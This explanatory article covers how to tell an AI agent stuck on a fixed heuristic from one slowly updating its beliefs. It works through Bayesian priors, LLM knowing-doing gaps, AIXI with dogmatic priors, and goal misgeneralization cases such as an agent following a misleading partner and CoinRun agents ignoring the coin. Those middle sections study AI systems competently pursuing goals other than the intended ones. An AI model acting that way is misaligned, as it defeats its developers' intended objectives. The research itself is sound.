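# How to tell whether an AI agent follows a fixed heuristic or is still updating its beliefs

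## What separates a stuck agent from a slow learner

An AI agent is a system that observes its situation, chooses an action and observes the result. Some agents are programs that learned to play a game. Others are language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, connected to tools that let them book a flight or edit a file. Any of them may repeat an action that keeps failing. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option B pays off half the time, and the agent's instructions include this fact. Option A has paid off on four of the last twenty trials, but the agent picks it again.

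An observer who sees only the picks can explain them in at least five ways:

1. The agent has no channel through which evidence could change what it does. It follows a fixed heuristic, a rule from situation to action that new evidence does not change.
2. The agent has beliefs about A but started from a dogmatic prior, a set of initial probabilities that no evidence it meets will overturn.
3. The agent started from a strong prior, one worth many observations, and is revising it correctly. Twenty trials are too few.
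4. The agent discounts the evidence. Either it moves in the right direction by less than it should, which is called conservatism, or it distrusts the source.
5. The agent has changed its belief about A, and its action has not followed.

A slow learner and a stuck agent need different remedies. A slow learner needs more evidence, and retraining it would waste effort and might destroy a prior that serves it well elsewhere. More evidence doesn't help an agent that cannot take it in or that assigns the truth zero probability. Its developers have to retrain or redesign it, and if they mistake it for a slow learner, they will wait for an improvement that never comes. An agent that distrusts its source may need only a better source. If an agent already believes A is the worse option but still chooses it, another trial won't help, because the agent is failing to act on what it believes.

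### Where evidence can enter

A language model's behavior can change through either its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, or its context, the text it reads before it answers. The context consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or documents that the surrounding software adds.

A deployed model can usually adapt only through its input. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it, after which it learns nothing from its users until the next version. This is true even of a chatbot that recalls a user's name. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the software keeps such facts in a separate database, and the model rereads them like any other attachment.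 *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that if an agent's parameters are fixed, all its adaptation has to come from the input.

An agent running on a frozen model with a fresh context on every trial therefore has no way to carry lessons from one trial to the next. It will pick A on trial 1,000 for the same reasons as on trial 1. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan and Taylor, 2026) compared frozen models with and without an external memory of short written rules drawn from earlier episodes. Both versions started level. The success rate then rose as the memory filled, but stayed flat from trial to trial without it. The pattern held for two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. The same weights did better once they received lessons from past episodes, though someone who saw only the flat success rate might have concluded that the model ignored evidence. The easiest test, and the first to run, is therefore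 to check whether the agent's failures appear in its input.

The frozen-weights rule has exceptions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can ship a new version as often as every five hours. The weights still don't change between versions, and each round of training uses billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so one user's reactions have very little effect.

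The language of belief fits learning from context better than it fits training. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) concludes from published tests that a trained model can approximate correct probabilistic prediction from its context in controlled tasks. This does not show that training, which adjusts the weights to reduce errors, works the same way. By a deployed model's prior, researchers therefore mostly mean what its weights lead it to expect before it reads the evidence. Nobody wrote that prior down, and *ECHO* (2026) names the implicit priors left over from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as one reason an agent's later beliefs are so hard to inspect.

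### Bayes' rule for a two-option choice

Suppose the agent considers just two hypotheses about option A: it is good and pays off 80% of the time, or it is bad and pays off 20% of the time. The prior is the probability that the agent gives to each hypothesis before a piece of evidence, say 0.9 for good and 0.1 for bad. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. A failure has likelihood 0.2 if A is good and 0.8 if A is bad. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence, and Bayes' rule gives it:

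P(good | failure) = P(good) × P(failure | good) ÷ P(failure)

The divisor is the overall probability of a failure, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The posterior for good is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69, which becomes the prior for the next trial. A second failure lowers it to 0.36 and a third to 0.12.

The agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of good. Each failure multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4, so after two failures they are 9 to 16.

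If the agent instead gives good a prior of 1 and bad a prior of 0, Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 on every trial, so the posterior for bad stays at 0 however often A fails. The agent applies the rule correctly but will never learn. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) point out more generally that a Bayesian agent's beliefs never leave the support of its prior, the set of possibilities that the prior leaves open. They add that, technicalities aside, more data leads such an agent to the truth if the truth lies within that support and the available information is rich enough to identify it.

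A dogmatic prior can break either condition. It may give the true hypothesis no probability, or give it some probability but still keep the agent from exploring. For example, an agent convinced that B is worthless never tries B, so it never sees the off-path evidence, which it would get only by acting differently. Theorists have proved that even AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable environment, can get permanently stuck this way.

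An agent whose prior excludes the truth cannot discover the problem on its own. Gelman and Shalizi point out that it still expects to converge on the truth and gives zero probability to the data that would prove otherwise. They recommend that someone outside the agent simulate data from its model and compare them with the real data. If A paid off 98% of the time, only about one in a trillion runs of ten trials would have two or fewer payoffs. A person who compares that figure with the record can reject the model without having a replacement.

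Bayes' rule is a useful standard for judging how language models update, but it describes their actual behavior poorly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on a range of examples and found that they generally violate the rule when they update in context, although models with suitable tools can already carry out complex updates. The direction and size of a violation still help to distinguish discounting from the other explanations.

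### A strong prior, trial by trial

Real payoff rates can take any value between 0 and 1, and for these statisticians often use a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, and they behave like a tally. An agent with a Beta(98, 2) prior acts as if it had already seen A pay off 98 times and fail twice. Each new payoff adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. After n trials with k payoffs, the agent's estimate of A's payoff rate is

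(98 + k) ÷ (100 + n)

The agent begins with an estimate of 0.98 for A. Suppose that A really pays off 20% of the time. After 10 trials, the expected tally is 100 payoffs and 10 failures, which gives an estimate of about 0.91. After 100 trials, the estimate is 118 ÷ 200, or 0.59. It falls to 0.5, the known rate of option B, only after 160 trials, when the tally is 130 to 130. An agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate picks A until about then, and on average it collects 48 fewer payoffs than it would have from B. Its reasoning is sound, but it learns slowly because its starting estimate carries the weight of 100 imaginary observations.

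The starting estimate does not reveal any of this. A Beta(9.8, 0.2) prior also begins at 0.98, but it crosses 0.5 at trial 16. The two agents' beliefs have the same content (what they predict now) but different weights (how many new observations the prediction is worth). Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this weight in language models in *Same Answer, Different Future*.

The table compares the slow learner with three other agents that also start with an estimate of about 0.98. The first has the same prior but gives each observation a quarter of the weight. The second is certain that the rate is 98%. The third allows only two rates, 98% with probability 0.99 and 90% with probability 0.01. All the figures assume that A succeeds on exactly a fifth of the trials.

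| Trials of A | Beta(98, 2), correct updating | Beta(98, 2), evidence counted at a quarter | Only 98% or 90% possible | Certain of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 160 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Before trial 160, all four agents make the same choice every time, so you can't tell them apart from a log of their actions. But within ten trials, you can tell the slow learner from the agent that is certain of 98% by their stated estimates.

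However, movement alone does not prove that an agent can learn. The agent whose prior allows only 98% or 90% drops to 0.90 within ten trials, slightly faster than the slow learner, and then stays there for good because 0.90 is the better fit of its two options. The difference becomes clear only in the longer series, where the slow learner is at 0.72 by trial 50 and still falling.

The agent that discounts the evidence is hard to distinguish from one with a stronger prior. Its estimates exactly match those of an agent that starts from Beta(392, 8) and updates correctly. To tell this conservatism from a stronger prior, an experimenter must either establish the prior independently, for example by supplying the early evidence in the experiment, or change the source of the evidence and see whether the speed of learning changes.

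Discounting evidence is not always a fault, either. A report from a source that is right 95% of the time should multiply the odds by 19, and a report from one that is right 55% of the time by only about 1.2. An agent that barely changes its belief after the second report is following Bayes' rule. An agent may also have reason to discount its own reading of the evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model scores how well each search result fits either outcome. The system can raise each likelihood to a power α, and an α below 1 shrinks every update, to correct for scores that would otherwise make the forecast too confident. With α at one half, two failures of option A shift the odds as much as one failure would without the discount.

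### Choices and stated probabilities

A choice between A and B shows only whether the agent's estimate is above or below 0.5. An experimenter can learn more by changing the threshold. If the alternative to A paid off 95% of the time, the slow learner would switch to it within ten trials, while the agent certain that A pays off 98% of the time would stay. This method takes many offers, though, and asking the agent once for its probability estimate might be enough.

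Whether an agent's stated probability can be used as a measure of its belief depends on the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. They used sixteen prompts for each case, asking for a probability in some and a decision in others. They then inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models, which acted almost as if they took an action once the inferred belief passed a threshold. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers.

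Weaker models' stated probabilities summarized their behavior less well, and their thresholds for acting shifted with the wording of the prompt. Many acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the same decision as a bet. An experimenter who tests a weak model with bets alone could mistake this higher threshold for a failure to update.

A single stated estimate is also noisy. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times from scratch and sampled repeated estimates after each run. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to take. A fall from 0.98 to 0.91 between two answers may therefore be noise, and showing a real shift requires repeated sampling.

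### When the belief moves and the action stays

All of this assumes that an agent acts on its beliefs. In Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues' *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), language models faced bandit tasks, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. The models had to score each option on its record so far, plus a bonus if they had seldom tried it, and then act on the scores. In 89% of the rationales, the computed scores identified the right option, but the models often chose a different one, a failure known as the knowing-doing gap.

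Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a starker version. Their agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. In three cases the model chose a direction even though it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way. The agent saw no record of its earlier moves, so it couldn't learn from past collisions, but it didn't need that record to avoid these moves because the wall was shown in the text it was given. Three cases show that the failure occurs, but not how often. The reports also came from separate queries, so the model may not have used the same information when it moved.

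In the same experiment, Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model preferred as its reasoning went on. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of the model's reports about the maze changed in only 14 of those cases. The model mostly changed its preferred move without correcting what it reported about its position. This is in some tension with the close fit between belief and action in Smolin and Wilder's best models, but they tested single decisions rather than sequences of moves, and they name other kinds of task as the next thing to test.

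When an agent's reports and actions disagree, researchers can look inside its network. They can train a small model, called a probe, to estimate a quantity such as the agent's position from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, researchers also run activation interventions, in which they change those numbers and check whether the output changes as predicted.

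The two methods can give very different impressions. Okcu and colleagues could use activations from late in the reasoning to predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move. When they pushed the same activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random push of equal size. Adding a sentence to the reasoning that asserted some other move was correct switched the preferred move in every case where the model had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. The researchers caution that the failed pushes do not prove that the model ignores the information, since a different edit might have worked.

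## A trained agent that keeps following a misleading partner

Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. Sometimes this produces an agent that is very good at the wrong task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes several such agents. One kept following a partner that led it astray, even though it had a memory and received its falling score as an input.

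### Spheres in a hidden order

The agent steers a figure through a simulated 3D landscape of obstacles and colored spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a particular order, which the environment picks at random at the start of each episode and never reveals. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), who built the agent at DeepMind, give the scoring rules in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. The agent always earns a point for the first sphere it visits. It then earns a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong sphere. After a mistake, it carries on as if the wrong sphere had been its first. The order is a loop that the agent can follow in either direction, so a random loop through five spheres has a one in twelve chance of being correct.

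An agent can find the order by trial and error or by watching someone who knows it. In training, a scripted expert often walked the correct route in front of the agent. The expert disappeared and reappeared at random, which favored agents that could remember the route. The agent received no reward for following itself, but a separate training objective pushed it to keep track of the expert's position.

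The agent's weights were frozen after training, so it could learn a new order only through its recurrent memory. This memory is a set of numbers that the network updates at each step from its latest input, which included the reward from the previous step. The memory worked well in 1,000 trials in which the expert demonstrated one of the two valid directions around the loop. Every correct loop that the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction.

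Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an anti-expert, a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. A sensible agent would follow the bot at first, lose a point and start exploring. The trained agent kept following the anti-expert and lost point after point. Across 100 random seeds, with five spheres in each world, it scored far worse than a policy of random actions. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. By comparison, Bhoopchand and colleagues report that their expert bot averaged 23.5 points in a flat five-sphere world of the same size.

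Bhoopchand's team had found the same weakness. When the bot walked the right route for the first half of an episode and a wrong one afterward, the agent followed it into the wrong spheres. When the bot showed a wrong route and then vanished, the agent kept repeating that route.

Shah and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the agent competently pursues the wrong goal, one that matched the intended goal in training. As long as every partner was right, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in order" required the same moves. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of competence rather than goal misgeneralization. Their definition concerns only behavior and does not require the network to represent a goal, so it leaves open whether the agent follows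 a rule or holds a belief about its partner.

### How much the lost points should have counted

The agent could use evidence, since what it saw the partner do changed where it went, even after the partner had gone. It updated its beliefs about the order of the spheres, but not about whether the partner was worth following.

Slow learning is a poor explanation for this, because the evidence against the partner was so strong. Suppose the agent began with odds of a million to one that its partner was reliable, and that with a reliable partner it would enter a wrong sphere by mistake one time in a hundred. An anti-expert leads it to a wrong sphere every time, so each lost point multiplies the odds of a bad partner by 100. Three lost points in a row bring the odds to even, and a fourth makes a bad partner 100 times more likely than a good one. If the agent made such mistakes one time in ten, it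 would take six lost points to reach even odds.

An expert that scores 23.5 points has entered about that many spheres, so an agent could lose about twenty points in an episode with an anti-expert, or somewhat fewer where obstacles slow the pair down. To remain unconvinced after twenty lost points, even at the weaker ratio of 10, the agent would have to start with odds of more than 10²⁰ to one in its partner's favor, which in practice can't be distinguished from certainty.

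Conservative updating does not explain why the agent keeps following its partner either. If the agent gave each lost point a quarter of its proper weight, it would need twelve lost points instead of three to reach even odds, but it would still stop following within the episode. Only an agent that gave its losses almost no weight would follow the partner to the end, and we would then have to explain why it learned to do that.

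### How training episodes become a prior

Memory-based meta-learning trains a network with a memory on many different tasks so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows why this training pushes a network toward Bayesian behavior.

Suppose that each training episode begins by drawing a hidden cause θ, such as the bias of a coin, with probability P(θ). The network never sees θ. It sees a sequence of tosses and pays a penalty whenever it gives the next toss a low probability. Many different coins can produce the same opening sequence, so the network does best if it predicts each continuation as often as that continuation followed in training. Written out, the best prediction is

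P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

where the sum runs over all the hidden causes. The term P(θ | past) is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives to an agent whose prior is P(θ), the frequency of each cause in training. If training coins have every bias equally often, the best estimate for heads after t tosses is (heads + 1) ÷ (t + 2). Nobody writes this formula into the network. Training approximates it because anything else costs more.

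The same reasoning applies to partners. If one training partner in a hundred had been an anti-expert, with blunders still at one in a hundred, about half of all first lost points would have come from following a bad partner. Among episodes with three lost points in a row, bad partners would have outnumbered good ones by about 10,000 to one, and training would have penalized any agent that kept following. But Bhoopchand and colleagues trained only with near-perfect experts. They varied the size of the world, the terrain, the obstacles, the partner's speed and how often it vanished, but the partner always knew the way, even in episodes where the agent lost a point with a partner present.

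In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on problems simple enough to have exact solutions. They trained recurrent networks on ten tasks that involved predicting the next observation and four that involved choosing repeatedly between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each 20-step episode had a hidden parameter drawn from a known distribution, so the researchers could calculate what a Bayesian agent with that prior would do. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were nearly identical to the Bayesian agent's. Networks that saw only a short window of recent steps did much worse.

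Two agents can give the same answers by different means, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. For coin flips, the Bayesian agent's state is essentially a count of heads and tails. The researchers gave both agents the same inputs and trained a small network to translate one agent's state into the other's. They then placed the translated state in the other agent and checked whether the output stayed the same. When they translated the trained agent's state into the Bayesian agent's, the output stayed almost exactly the same.

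Translating in the opposite direction, from the Bayesian agent's state to the network's, often failed. The researchers suspect that the networks store details the task does not need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give a Bayesian agent the same count but may leave the network in two different states, and the count alone cannot determine which state the network is in.

Surprisingly, the states of untrained networks often translated into the Bayesian agent's states about as well as those of trained networks on the lever tasks. This is probably because a large random network gives nearly every history its own state, so a translator can recover the counts from that state even if the network doesn't use them.

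These experiments support the idea that a training distribution can become a prior. They don't show what an agent does when the truth lies outside that prior, because the test tasks came from the same distributions as the training tasks. The theory doesn't settle this either, because Ortega and colleagues assume that the true cause is among those in training. They note that a network's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on how it happens to generalize. Losing points for a long time alongside a partner that looks faithful is such an input, or close to one. Bhoopchand's team describe their agent as approximately Bayes-optimal based on this earlier work, but that is an interpretation of how they trained it. They did not check the agent against an exact Bayesian solution.

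### Certainty about partners, or a rule for following them

Two explanations fit the agent's behavior about equally well. The agent may have a dogmatic prior that assigns zero probability to bad partners. It would then receive plenty of contrary evidence, unlike an agent that avoids off-path evidence, but would have no hypothesis which that evidence could support. Or training may have produced a fixed heuristic for trust, which is to follow the partner and remember the route.

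Bhoopchand and colleagues found one unit in the agent's memory whose activity jumps whenever the agent enters a sphere. When the agent is alone, the jump is smaller if it loses a point for entering. When the expert partner is present, the loss no longer has this effect. So information about the loss does reach the memory, but the partner's presence cancels its influence on that unit. We would expect this if training had taught the network that its losses are uninformative while it has a partner to follow. But the evidence comes from one unit over a few plotted episodes, and the team reports no test of whether changing the unit changes the agent's behavior.

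Alternatively, the agent may register that its partner is bad and follow anyway. The researchers trained a probe to detect whether a partner was present, but they did not test whether the agent's memory encoded the partner's reliability. The agent may also have had no good alternative to following. In a small, empty world, a similar agent learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the right order of spheres by experimenting on its own. Bhoopchand's team wanted to study imitation, so they kept their main agent from reaching that last stage by making the worlds harder as it improved, and it cannot solve the task alone. If it had stopped trusting its partner, it might still not have found the right route, though it could have stopped entering spheres and kept its score near zero.

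A few experiments could separate the explanations. The table gives the behavior that each would predict.

| Experiment | Slow learner | Certain that partners are reliable | Fixed rule of following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer episodes with an anti-expert | Leaves eventually | Stays | Stays |
| Partners that are right 90%, 50% or 10% of the time | Leaves the worst partner soonest | Follows all of them | Follows all of them |
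| False losses while a good partner leads | May leave | Stays, but may correct its own path | Does not react |

Longer episodes are practical because the agent could recall a route for several times as long as the expert had taken to show it. But training episodes lasted 1,800 steps, and in episodes longer than that, the agent might fail to leave its partner because its memory failed.

If partners vary in reliability, the break-even point can be calculated. A partner that picks the right next sphere with probability p earns its follower about 2p − 1 points per sphere, so following gains points on average only if p is above one half. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested experts with noisy movements. The agent could still work out and recall the route with up to 30% noise, and it could follow successfully at 50%. But these experts moved erratically toward the right sphere, whereas a misleading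 partner goes straight to a wrong one. The team also measured scores, not how soon the agent stopped following.

The false-loss test is meant to make the hardest distinction, between an agent that is certain of its partner and one that follows its partner by a fixed rule. An agent that is certain of its partner has to blame a lost point on something else, most plausibly its own steering, and might respond by following more closely. An agent that only applies the rule has no reason to react to the loss.

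A developer could also retrain the agent with a few bad partners. If the new agent followed each partner at first and left after a few losses, this would show that the network can learn to judge partners and that the narrow training history caused the original failure. It would not show whether the original agent had a prior or a rule, but the same retraining would fix either one. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), the journal version of their paper, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with varied experts, including some that pursue other objectives. They expect the agent to learn whom to copy and when to explore, but do not report trying this.

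Another approach changes what the training rewards. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if the uncertainty were known, and it describes training methods that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge. The methods worked in simple decision experiments. An agent trained this way might slow down beside a partner unlike any it has encountered.

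### Learning in the weights: Tree Gridworld

Another agent in Shah and colleagues' collection also did badly for a long time but recovered. In Tree Gridworld, the agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and earns a point for each one it chops. New trees appear more often when more are standing. By the researchers' formula, the chance of a new tree per step is about 0.22 with five trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none.

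The agent runs in 256 copies of the world at once, and its weights keep changing throughout, so training and use are not separate. At first it moves randomly and rarely chops a tree. As it improves, its reward climbs, until it chops even the last few trees and strips most of the worlds bare. It then gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave trees alone when only one to three remain, and the forest recovers. By the end, it mostly waits to chop until at least seven trees are standing, and the worlds usually contain six to nine.

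The agent was a slow learner with very little evidence to learn from, though someone who watched only the collapse could have mistaken it for a fixed tree-chopping program. If all 256 worlds were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere only about once every 3,900 steps. With the minimum growth rate set to zero, the agent still cut down every tree. It never recovered, even though it could still learn, because it had destroyed its source of evidence.

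### A memory with little to record: CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player collects a coin while dodging enemies. Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment. When they moved the coin to the middle of the level, the agent typically ran past it to the end. Its score barely changed when they made the coin invisible, so it probably collected the few coins it did by bumping into them on the way.

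The agent in this replication had a recurrent memory, so it could in principle have carried information from one moment to the next. But Shah and colleagues do not mention a reward input in their description of the network, and even with one, the agent could have learned little from the game's rewards. The anti-expert's follower lost a point at each wrong sphere, whereas an agent that runs past a coin simply gains nothing, as at every step before. A fixed heuristic of heading right explains this behavior, so we need not assume that the agent has a belief about where the reward is.

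The researchers then varied the coin's position in training. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to vary partners in training, but learning to detect an anti-expert is harder than learning a better rule for moving. An agent that has learned to head for coins can see them, so it doesn't need to revise any belief while it plays. An anti-expert may look just like a helpful partner, so the agent would have to infer from its own losses that the partner is bad.

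The length of training episodes can matter as well as their variety. In Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents earned points for apples and picked up shields as protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps.

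A prompt can be too narrow in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic. Each had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. They had instructed it to ask about unknown variables, but every example included a question before the answer.

### Later work on goal misgeneralization

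*Institutional AI* (2026) presents Di Langosco and colleagues' results, including CoinRun, as the most direct empirical support for the idea that goals emerge spontaneously in trained systems. It also describes their maze agents, which had always found cheese in the upper right corner and later went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. But this behavior doesn't show that the agents have a goal, since they could also be following a steering rule that used to work.

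*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the advice to diversify training more precise by comparing two training objectives. The standard objective maximizes average reward over the training situations. The alternative minimizes the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score in a situation. If bad partners appeared in one training episode in 10,000, an agent that followed them blindly would lose almost no reward on average, and approximate training might never correct it. The same agent would do very badly on the second objective, which judges it by its worst situation.

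The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, randomly varied training still produced the failure. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the intended policy. Adding a few bad partners to the sphere game might therefore not be enough unless the training method gives those rare episodes extra weight. Regret-based training can also search only among the situations that its designers' generator can produce, and the sphere game's generator produced no dishonest partners.

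*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. It adds an estimator that judges whether a target is feasible, so that the agent can reject a bad one before pursuing it. It argues that this reduces goal misgeneralization by making the agent less likely to favor problematic targets. But the anti-expert's spheres were all within easy reach, so a check on feasibility alone would have approved them all.

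## AIXI with a dogmatic prior: a Bayesian agent that never changes course

The agent in the sphere game kept following its partner as evidence against that partner accumulated. An agent can also get stuck without seeing contrary evidence, even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The clearest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts with a probability for every computable environment, or every world that a computer program could simulate. Simpler worlds get exponentially more probability. AIXI updates these probabilities with each observation and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the worlds. No other agent does better on that average, though some do better in particular worlds. No computer can run AIXI, because none can compute the average exactly. AIXI is still useful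 for diagnosis because its failures can't come from faulty reasoning or a shortage of computing power.

### How the prior works

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy, written π, specifies an action for every possible history. The value V of a policy is the expected future reward from following it, with later rewards weighted less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

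*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs, for any computable policy π, a prior that makes AIXI follow π. The construction starts with the ordinary mixture, the weighted average of all computable environments. It then defines a second world that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, which the paper calls hell. The dogmatic prior puts most of its weight on this second world and a little on the ordinary mixture. A tidier version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets these weights at exactly 1 − ε and ε, for any small positive ε.

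Suppose ε is 0.01, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the threatening world. While the agent follows π, both worlds give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds by 1 at each step, and after a million steps they are still 99 to 1.

The agent then compares its options. Following π has the same value V in both worlds. Deviating earns nothing in the threatening world and at most 1 in the ordinary one:

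value of following π = ε × V + (1 − ε) × V = V

value of deviating ≤ ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε

The theorem is that for any computable policy π and any positive ε, some prior over all computable environments keeps AIXI on π until its expected future reward, V, falls to ε or below. Whenever V is above ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one under that prior.

Suppose A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, B gives the same reward with probability 0.5, and π is "always choose A". Even if the ordinary mixture assigns B exactly the right probability of reward, the agent's expected reward for switching to B is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, compared with 0.2 for staying with A, so it stays with A forever.

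### What follows from the theorem

The policy can be arbitrarily bad, provided that it earns some reward. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third digit right earns one third of a point per step, which is enough to keep AIXI following it, even though random guessing would earn one half. Only an agent that considers nothing beyond the next reward is immune in this task, because a threat about the distant future doesn't affect it.

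One corollary removes most of the condition on future reward. For any computable policy π and any positive ε, some prior makes AIXI perform almost identically to π in every environment μ:

|V(AIXI in μ) − V(π in μ)| < ε

The proof relies on discounting. Rewards far in the future count for almost nothing, so the prior only needs to keep the agent following π for a finite number of steps, and a low enough threshold ensures this. If the agent has a finite lifetime, a suitable prior can make any policy the only optimal one throughout.

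The other corollaries concern a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed. It scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different prior. Under some priors, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative standard of intelligence, because the scores depend on the prior.

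### Telling this agent from a fixed rule

An observer cannot distinguish this agent from a program that always picks A by its actions alone, but can learn more from its predictions. Leike notes that while a Bayesian agent follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. So the agent learns that A gives a reward 20% of the time, and if that rate changed, its estimate would eventually change too. It continues to expect very bad results from B.

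An experimenter who can't read those predictions can lower A's payoff rate instead. If it fell to 0.3%, the agent would eventually value staying at about 0.003, less than the 0.005 it expects from switching, and it would try B. A program that always picks A would keep picking it. The cut has to be very large, because at a rate of 1% the agent would still stay, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it was following a fixed rule.

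The experimenter could also override the agent's choice and make it take B. A single payoff would free the agent to change course by ruling out the threatening world, where that payoff has zero probability. A failure would double the odds of the threatening world, from 99:1 to 198:1, because failure is certain in that world and has a probability of one half in the ordinary one. The experimenter may therefore have to force several trials in a row.

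Telling the agent about B would not change its course, even if it watched a recording of another player repeatedly winning with B. The agent is still following π while it watches, and by construction both worlds predict everything it sees on that path equally well, so the recording cannot help it tell them apart. It can only learn what happens off that path by deviating from π.

### When the truth has no probability

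The dogmatic prior of Leike and Hutter gives every computable world some probability, so one payoff from B can overturn it. If an agent instead gives the truth zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability. Statisticians advise against this with Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for what logic alone settles. Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

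If ε were exactly zero, the agent would be certain that any deviation leads to hell. If it were then forced to try B and received a reward, it would have observed something it considered impossible. Updating on that observation with Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the agent's next beliefs would be undefined.

Giving the real world a nonzero prior probability is difficult when it contains other learning agents, because a full description of that world includes their beliefs about everyone else. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this requirement a grain of truth. They extend AIXI to an agent that predicts its own actions along with its surroundings, and much of their work goes into making sure that its set of possible worlds includes the real one. Even then, they can guarantee in general only that its predictions converge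 to the truth. This doesn't ensure good choices, since an agent with a dogmatic prior can predict accurately along the one path it follows and still choose badly.

Often the truth is missing because nobody thought of it, which statisticians call misspecification. The agent that considered only payoff rates of 98% and 90% had this problem, and it settled on 90%, the closer of its two wrong options. Gelman and Shalizi explain that, in general, the posterior concentrates on whichever available models give the data the highest expected likelihood, and the odds against the rest grow exponentially with the number of observations. For that agent, two payoffs in ten trials turned odds of 99 to 1 against the 90% rate into odds of about 3,300 to 1 in its favor.

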